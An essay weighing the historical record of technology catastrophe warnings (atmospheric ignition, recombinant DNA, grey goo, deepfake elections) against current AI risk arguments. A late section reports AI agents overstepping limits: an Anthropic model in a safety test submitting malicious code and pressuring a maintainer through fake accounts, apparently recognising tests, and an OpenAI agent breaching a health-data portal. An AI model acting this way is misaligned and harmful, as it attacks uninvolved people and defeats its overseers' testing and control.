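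In 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that useful comparisons don't need such close similarity. He suggested looking at all the times when someone had predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. The reply is clever because Yudkowsky's own claim belongs in that class. But nobody has listed the other members, which would have to include sound predictions of the atomic bomb as well as failed predictions of the Second Coming.

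Yudkowsky gave his fullest criticism in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". A blogger called taw had grouped the idea of an AI-driven intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which in taw's view had never come true. Hanson had grouped the next great change with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated from the earlier growth rates that the economy would then double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that he had chosen the right class.

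Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. In his view, a student's next essay passes this test but self-improving AI doesn't, so he considers comparisons with farming or the prophet Daniel mere analogies. Hanson replied in the comments that outside and inside views differ only in degree. He said an outside view uses surface features that have proved useful before, while an inside view uses more abstract concepts and longer chains of inference. To him, the real issue was how well grounded those concepts were, and he denied trying to end the conversation. Both men have a point. A long chain of plausible steps can easily contain a bad one, but putting AI in a class with the Book of Daniel doesn't reveal which step is bad.

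Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover extending trends, deferring to a crowd, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that people trusted the other methods because of the reputation reference classes had earned. He recommended that people keep using reference classes but drop the phrase and say exactly which method they are using. A reviewer thought this went too far, since people misuse plenty of good words. But the complaint fits many lists of failed predictions, which present a handful of analogies as if they were a measured rate.

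Choosing a different comparison class can also make AI look more dangerous. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) compares AI with the largest technological changes instead of with earlier warnings. It argues that farming and industry both harmed most of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations benefited. The evidence for a wider pattern is thin. The author got a list of five great transformations from ChatGPT, which mentioned their short-term harms only after a leading question. The author admits that there are very few cases, and that the emergence of a smarter species might be a better comparison than farming or industry.

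### Five classes of warning

Five classes come up often in arguments about AI. Nobody has a complete list for any of them, so their records are only approximate.

Moral panics about media and leisure include the alarms over novels, radio, comic books and Dungeons & Dragons. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded with a strict code of self-censorship. The information scientist Carol Tilley later compared the book with Wertham's case notes and found that he had altered and combined what children told him. The predicted ruin of a generation has not happened in any of these cases, although smaller harms are hard to rule out. These panics are a fair comparison for fears that chatbots will make students lazy, but a poor one for AI risk, because they were about how media and games affect people, not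 about technology acting on its own.

Health and environmental warnings, such as those about lead, asbestos and saccharin, have a mixed record, as Mazur's count and the 88 alleged cases of needless regulation show. They resemble warnings about AI in that companies profit from the suspected hazard while governments wait for proof. But researchers can test a suspect substance on rats, and they have no comparable test for the risk of extinction.

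Some warnings come from the people who built or discovered the technology. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that patients who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes, and within a few years resistant infections were common in hospitals. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck predicted a nuclear arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later. Builders can also have selfish reasons to warn. In 1889 Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, said he would like to prohibit alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold. Alternating current did kill people, but engineers learned to make it safe enough for homes.

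Experts' warnings about their own fields are the natural comparison for AI researchers who say that their field could end in catastrophe. The record of such warnings looks good, but people remember Fleming and Franck because they were right. Other warnings can't be judged yet. In December 2024, for example, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, made of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the 38 had been working towards such organisms.

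Warnings of human extinction from a technology are the closest match in severity. Early in the Cold War, Bertrand Russell argued that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of these happened. In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. People are still alive, so no warning of extinction has come true. Scientists have refuted some of them, but the dangers of nuclear war and engineered disease remain.

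Religious prophecies have the worst record of any kind of warning. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years, counted them from 457 BC, and expected Christ to return in about 1843. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops unharvested. As recently as September 2025, people on TikTok were preparing for the Rapture. Critics of AI risk see the same urgency and close-knit groups of believers among people who warn about AI. But no observation could have changed Miller's arithmetic. An estimate that changes with the results of experiments is a different kind of forecast, though it may still be a bad one.

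### Criteria that don't need hindsight

A warning is easy to call foolish once the danger has failed to appear. In 2023 a writer concerned about AI risk called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would cause catastrophe. It would record, among other things, whether people working on the technology shared the fear and whether the claims could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The writer suggested spending up to $20,000 to have it ready in about two months. Nobody appears to have built it. The closest substitutes are the collections by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner, but they cover mostly health and the environment.

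A useful dataset would need criteria that researchers could apply without knowing how each warning turned out. Five seem reasonable: who gave the warning, whether they described a mechanism, what evidence existed at the time, how severe the harm would be, and whether people could reverse it. Researchers should read only sources written before the outcome, and record their judgments before looking up what happened. The table applies these criteria to some of the warnings in this history.

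| Warning | Who gave it | Mechanism | Evidence at the time | Harm feared | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books (1954) | An outside critic | Children imitate crimes | Unreliable case notes | Delinquency | Yes |
| CFCs (1974) | Independent chemists | Chlorine destroys ozone | Laboratory chemistry | Skin cancer, ecological damage | Over decades |
| Bomb igniting the air (1942) | Its designers | Nitrogen nuclei fuse | Nuclear physics, with gaps | Extinction | No |
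| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Scientists in the field | Altered bacteria infect people | Tumours in laboratory animals | Epidemics | Perhaps not |
| Grey goo (1986) | A theorist of the field | Machines copy themselves | Living cells do so, but no machine did | Extinction | No |
| Second Coming (1843) | A preacher | None that anyone could test | Scripture | End of the world | No |
| AI risk | Builders and outsiders | Capable systems escape human control | Behaviour of weaker systems | Up to extinction | Probably not |

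People who build a technology usually know more about it than outsiders, and a warning is more persuasive if the person giving it stands to lose by it. If the warning explains how the harm would happen, other people can check the explanation. The severity and reversibility of the harm also matter for the comparison, even though they don't make a warning more likely to be true, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors.

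The criteria do not separate true warnings from false ones, since the warning about grey goo fits them nearly as well as the warning about CFCs. Anyone who proposes such criteria also knows what AI risk looks like, and might choose ones that exclude the most embarrassing comparisons. The safest use of the table is therefore to find the closest cases, including unwelcome ones, and see how each turned out and why.

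### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might destroy the planet. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen. If a bomb made nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they could fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took this worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion who later headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division.

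Bethe soon concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski examine the problem thoroughly at Los Alamos. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while electrons in the air lose energy as radiation, which escapes. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up their comparison of the two rates in 1946. They concluded that at any temperature "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", in a passage that Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints.

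The margin was not enormous. The ratio of energy losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. At that point the air would still lose 1.6 units of energy for every unit that fusion produced, so the fire would go out. Only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat the air that much, and in a volume that large the electrons would lose even more energy by passing it to particles of light. According to Discover, the report said this further loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible". Yet the report concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

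Bethe had no such reservations. He said in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire. In a popular version of the story, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to go ahead because the odds of disaster were slightly below three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Bethe rejected it. Before the first test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

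Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a warning of extinction from one of the technology's own builders. It was a false alarm, so sceptics can fairly cite it. But the physicists dismissed it because they worked out what would have to happen for the air to burn and found that it could not, not because earlier predictions of doom had failed. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be, because no established theory predicts what a more capable system will do the way physics predicts how hot gas loses energy.

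Calculations can also leave out something important. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as six million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. The fallout made Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. A mistake of that kind in the 1946 report would have had worse consequences.

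### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread from person to person, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, so many laboratories could soon do similar work.

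In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for the experiments they thought more dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into formal rules in 1976.

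Scientists then tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the mice rarely or never became infected, and that the DNA was far less dangerous inside the bacteria than in the virus. The government relaxed its rules, and by 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake.

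The warning from Berg and colleagues about particular epidemics was probably a false alarm. It disrupted research fairly little, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Berg and colleagues had also said that they did not know how large the danger was. The broader worry, that someone might engineer a more dangerous disease, remains. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

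The Asilomar warning, like the warning about AI, came from researchers in the field who feared something that could multiply after it escaped. But biologists could begin with a weakened organism in a sealed room and learn from it how a stronger one would behave. AI developers also test their systems, but a system capable of overpowering people might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, which *E. coli* could not do. There was also less money at stake in 1974, when most of the research depended on government grants and the biotechnology industry hardly existed.

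### Grey goo

Grey goo is the sceptics' best example. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Starting with one machine, if every machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of materials. Drexler warned that tough machines feeding on living things could reduce the biosphere to dust.

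Serious people took up the idea. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up research into self-replicating machines, along with some kinds of genetic engineering and robotics. A few years later, campaigners at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of nanotechnology arms races and called for a single international body to control development. They thought the technology might arrive within about ten years. Much of this closely resembles what people say about AI today.

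Nobody has built these machines, and most researchers now think they are decades away at best. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they were physically impossible, because the "fingers" needed to place each atom would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler disputed that. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that accidental goo had never been the main danger, because factories don't need machines that can survive and reproduce in the wild. Somebody would have to design such machines deliberately, and doing so would be very difficult. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

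These two failures have different implications for AI. The first, a failed promise, mainly shows that a technology can look inevitable on paper even when no one can build it. That was a good reason to doubt AI risk when AI could do very little, but it is a much weaker reason now that the technology exists and people use it.

The second failure is more relevant. Drexler had assumed that useful machines would have the dangerous property, when engineers could get the benefits without it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that people could likewise have highly capable AI in the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, without a single agent pursuing its own goals. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether developers avoid building such agents, and there is money in building systems that act independently, whereas nobody would have bought a wild nanomachine.

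Sceptics also point out that some of the same people, including Drexler and Yudkowsky, moved from worrying about nanotechnology to worrying about AI. This is misleading about Drexler, who thinks the usual stories of AI takeover exaggerate the danger and criticises them in much of his 2019 report. The criticism is stronger against people who believed nanotechnology was imminent and have never explained why that forecast was wrong.

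### What does survival prove?

Nobody could look back on a warning of human extinction that came true, because there would be no survivors. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out how this kind of selection effect distorts the record of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among the periods that observers survive, the share with a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, then of 1,000 periods, 500 have no catastrophe and another 50 have one that somebody survives. Survivors therefore find a catastrophe in 50 of 550 periods, or 9 per cent, although the true rate was 50 per cent. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, Q is zero, and anyone looking back finds none,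 however high P was. People would therefore find that every past warning of extinction had been wrong, whether the risk had been high or low.

Some people think survival is still evidence about how large a threat was. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would surely be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. By the same reasoning, people who have survived several supposed threats of extinction have some evidence that the threats were small. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat this kind of evidence, because nobody could have observed the opposite outcome.

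Even if Leslie is right, survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there have been ten separate warnings of extinction. If each had a 50 per cent chance of coming true, humanity would have survived all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so survival would be strong evidence against risks that high. If each had a 10 per cent chance, humanity would have survived all ten 35 per cent of the time, so survival would favour the view that the threats were all imaginary by less than three to one.

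Researchers can also get around the selection effect. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noted that if natural events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. This also helps to show that colliders are safe, since colliders only repeat what cosmic rays already do. The calculation doesn't apply to AI, because AI does not occur in nature.

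Disasters that fall short of extinction also provide evidence. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, several should have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and survivors would have recorded it. The absence of any such case is somewhat reassuring about technologies whose harm grows gradually, but less so about any that would do little damage before doing a great deal.

People who worry about AI should be careful about citing the selection effect, because bad forecasters can cite it as easily as good ones. The students of the Great Pyramid could also say that nobody would have been left to confirm their prediction if it had come true.

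The effect also doesn't excuse failed warnings of lesser disasters. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions would have been alive to say that he was right. People would also have survived to record Russell's barbarism or his world government. Much of what people fear from AI would leave survivors too, including an attack that kills millions or a loss of control that leaves people alive but powerless. Warnings like these can build up a good or bad record, and the people who give them are accountable for it.

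## How have warnings about AI itself fared so far?

Warnings about AI have a mixed record. Fears about the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were mostly false alarms at the time. Some warnings about misuse and about AI agents have since come true on a small scale. Nobody can yet judge the most serious warning, that AI more capable than people will escape human control, because nobody has built such systems.

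### The new lists

Several lists of failed predictions now consist entirely of forecasts about AI. Patrick Grady's online archive, Boys Who Cried AI, has 37 entries dated between 1958 and 2026. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 from 30 people, including six from Elon Musk. An anonymous website called Steamed Hams has a category for "This is SO DANGEROUS we can't release it" and another for claims that proved correct.

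The lists consist mostly of failed promises, though Grady's title suggests false alarms. Keenable's list, for example, includes the promise of a million robotaxis by 2020. Only two of the 44 predictions underestimated AI, and almost none forecast a catastrophe, so the lists are mainly evidence about timing.

The new lists, like the old ones, have problems with quotations. Grady quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as giving nanotechnology a "greater than 70% chance" of arriving between 2003 and 2015, citing Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. The body of that essay doesn't contain this quotation and instead quotes Yudkowsky's guess as "no later than 2010". Grady's version may come from somewhere else, but readers can't check it in the cited source. Keenable cites Grady's archive for one of its entries.

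### Did OpenAI say GPT-2 was too dangerous to release?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word of a text that could write a page of fairly coherent prose. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. People now usually remember OpenAI as having called the model "too dangerous to release". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, uses that phrase for the announcement in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026).

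The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its decision an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). None of these would have been a catastrophe. The model also had obvious weaknesses, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water.

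OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. The delay is unlikely to have averted much harm, because it lasted only nine months and anyone could download the full model afterwards.

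Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, thought from the start that the caution over GPT-2 was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he recalls going to a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the model, where he represented Google and planned to argue this view. GPT-2 then did "exactly zero damage to anyone", but Carlini now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and people were right to worry about its successors. He wrote this in the week before he joined Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting AI as powerful, but he was also admitting a mistake.

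OpenAI's warning was partly about later models. In August 2019 it wrote that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In October 2026 it reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the outlets were small or medium-sized and that some legitimate ones published the stories. This is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019, and it happened with a much better model.

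A sceptic could reply that almost any warning about a technology will eventually look right if the technology keeps improving. That is a fair criticism of the timing, since OpenAI held back a model when it turned out not to have needed to. But the prediction that better models would be easier to misuse could have been wrong, and so far it has been correct.

### The deepfake elections

The forecasts about elections were more alarming and had a clear date. In 2024, 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote, according to *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (Schneier, 2024). That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was making it worse. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, described the nightmare to Michigan Public (2024) as a bombshell image, video or recording released around election day that would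 "set the world on fire".

Warnings that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections did not come true. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Union elections that summer, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). In the United States, the News Literacy Project catalogued nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked 6 per cent of them to generative AI. The best-known fake of the year was a recorded phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The political consultant who commissioned it said he had wanted to raise the alarm about AI.

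In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. The database covers only known cases, so it could have missed successful fakes, but Kapoor and Narayanan found similarly low totals elsewhere.

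People disagree about why the predicted wave of AI election misinformation never came. PetaPixel's explanation is largely that AI images didn't yet look real enough, which would mean that better images could cause harm in later elections. Kapoor and Narayanan think better images would change little, because partisans look for falsehoods that fit what they already believe and are satisfied with crude edits. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse.

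The images have since improved. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers got several chatbots to produce realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Campaigns also used AI in their advertisements, which Solender (2026) covered for Axios in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Both reports appeared before the votes were counted, so they can't show whether a fake changed any result.

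The more persistent harm may be that people stop believing real pictures. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts were worried about this. There was already some sign of it in 2024, when social media users mistook real photographs for AI images more often than the reverse. Louis Anslow, the curator of Pessimists Archive, allowed for later trouble when he headlined a July 2024 article *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

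### Yudkowsky's dated predictions

Anyone looking for failed predictions by people worried about AI would naturally look to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel, who is also worried about AI, collected several of Yudkowsky's predictions, two of which had clearly failed. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

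Neither forecast was a warning that AI would kill everyone by some date. The nanotechnology forecast warned about the technology behind grey goo, while the AI forecast was hopeful, since Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive in time to protect people from nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he also gave 2010 as a target date, explaining that "I am not projecting the course of the future". He made a plainer forecast in an email (Yudkowsky, 2002), saying he expected smarter-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, and more probably between 2008 and 2015.

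Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world. But AI has needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel thinks this makes that scenario look very overconfident, although a sudden leap could still happen.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had first meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Such a pattern would have been much better evidence than a selection of examples, but he dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

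The nanotechnology case still counts against Yudkowsky's judgment. He was confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, organised his working life around that belief, and was wrong. One critic answered that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that those with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. Garfinkel replied that someone can be very original without giving reliable probabilities. He is right, and that is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom on trust, but it is no reason to ignore his arguments or other people's. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called "extremely high".

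### Warnings without a deadline

A dated warning is a prediction that a harm will happen by a certain time. A conditional warning is a prediction of what will happen if people build a certain kind of system, and it has neither failed nor come true until they build it.

Critics sometimes count conditional warnings as failures. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, reprinted from Pessimists Archive, concludes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". In a 1960 paper, Wiener wrote that machines' dominance over people would come nearer "if the machines become more and more efficient" and work at a higher and higher psychological level. His forecast of mass unemployment has not come true so far. But he set no date for machines' dominance, and for decades machines were far too weak to meet his condition.

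| Warning | Deadline or condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (1999): nanotechnology kills everyone by default | 2010 | Failed |
| Deepfakes throw elections into chaos | 2024 | Failed |
| OpenAI (2019): people use language models to fake news | None | Happened, but not with GPT-2 |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023): AI becomes smarter than people and may escape control | Smarter AI between 2028 and 2043 | Open |
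| Wiener (1960): machines dominate people | Machines become capable enough | Open |

Suppose that at the end of 2023 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent a year, while another expected none before AI surpassed people at nearly everything. The first person would have given three safe years a probability of 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The second would have given them nearly 100 per cent, as would a sceptic who thought AI was harmless. Three safe years are therefore evidence against the first person's view, by a ratio of about two to one, but they are not evidence for the sceptic's view over the second person's.

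Sceptics object that this protects the people who give the warning from being proved wrong, because they can always say that the dangerous system hasn't arrived yet. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when it will arrive, so he can't get the date wrong, but nobody can check his accuracy either. The objection is a good reason to give such people no credit for accuracy, but it doesn't make the warning false. The claim that superhuman AI will be safe is just as hard to test today.

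People who give conditional warnings can make them easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to see. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, publishes predictions for the coming year and grades them afterwards. One prediction was that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would cause the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The report graded this "partial" because AI risks had reached the UN Security Council, though it couldn't establish that an attack had led to an emergency debate. The grade seems generous, but readers can see the reasoning and disagree.

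### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of the early signs that people predicted have now appeared. Norbert Wiener wrote in a 1949 article that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". In 2026, developers and testers reported many small cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be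 harmful.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government health-data portal. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

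These cases weaken one of the oldest replies to such warnings. The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener that a machine "does not possess a will", and Marc Andreessen later made a similar argument by comparing AI to a toaster. Samuel may still be right, but an agent evidently doesn't need a will to do damage while pursuing a task.

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and they don't show that a stronger system would cause one. The British test ran with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the replays, which is encouraging, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, so they might behave worse outside tests. The 19 published cases can't show how often agents misbehave.

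Warnings about computer security have come true on a larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before others gained the same ability to find them. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) observes that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had evidence. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some decades old.

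Two months later Anthropic released the model with added safeguards, and Marcus called the episode "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped and that "the world has not ended". Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, but its warning was about attacks on software, so the world's survival doesn't show that the warning was wrong. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

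The number of known security flaws is a better test. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that share really held steady, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. But defenders find many of the flaws in order to fix them, and there has been no general collapse of computer systems.

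### Crying wolf

In December 2024, Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that AI safety advocates had the same problem as the boy who cried wolf, because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms for fun until the villagers stop coming. They are right that he is unreliable, but they lose the sheep when a wolf does come.

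A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who worries about AI risk asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that seemed to qualify. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers were mostly sympathetic. The writer did find proposals for strict rules on models that now look harmless. One think tank's 2023 report set the threshold for models that could pose an existential risk at a level of computing power that existing models had already passed.

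The writer correctly argued that calling for a rule is different from predicting a disaster without it. A fire code, for example, doesn't predict that a particular building will burn. But people who hear that a model might threaten humanity, and then use it for everyday tasks like writing emails, will reasonably trust the next such warning less.

Marcus also worries about lost credibility, although he wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said superhuman AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and convinced officials that the technology was vital to national security. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when such AI does arrive. He quotes another critic, Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong", but the passage doesn't identify any of those forecasts.

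Some of Marcus's own doubts now look wrong. In a mid-2025 passage that he includes in the essay, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention. About a year later, OpenAI was publishing cases in which they had done so with bad results. His argument about publicity could still be right, because exaggeration can enrich a company whether or not its product later improves.

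None of these writers measured whether people have stopped listening. If they have, only those whose predictions failed should lose credibility. Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology is no reason to distrust Carlini, who began as a sceptic. But the public may not distinguish between them, and one person's failed deadline can damage the credibility of everyone who gives a similar warning.

The Forum writer therefore advised people to stress their uncertainty and to describe strict rules as precautions. Commenters objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. The writer also accepted that if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the people who warned of it cried wolf.

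## How poor a record would justify dismissing a warning of catastrophe?

People use failed predictions to argue both that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and that they can ignore the possibility. But an unlikely catastrophe can still be worth guarding against, which is why people insure their homes against fire. How poor a record would justify ignoring a warning depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it would prevent.

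### When a precaution pays

A precaution is worth its cost if:

probability of the harm × share of the harm it would prevent × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose that 1 warning in 50 is true, and that some measure would prevent half of the harm. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than 1 per cent of the loss (1/50 × 1/2). For a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, it would be worth spending up to $1 billion, even though the warning is 98 per cent likely to be false. If only 1 warning in 10,000 is true, the limit falls to $5 million, which might pay for some research but not much else.

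| Share of warnings that are true | Most that a measure can cost if it prevents half the harm | Limit for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 12.5% of the loss | $12.5 billion |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | $5 million |

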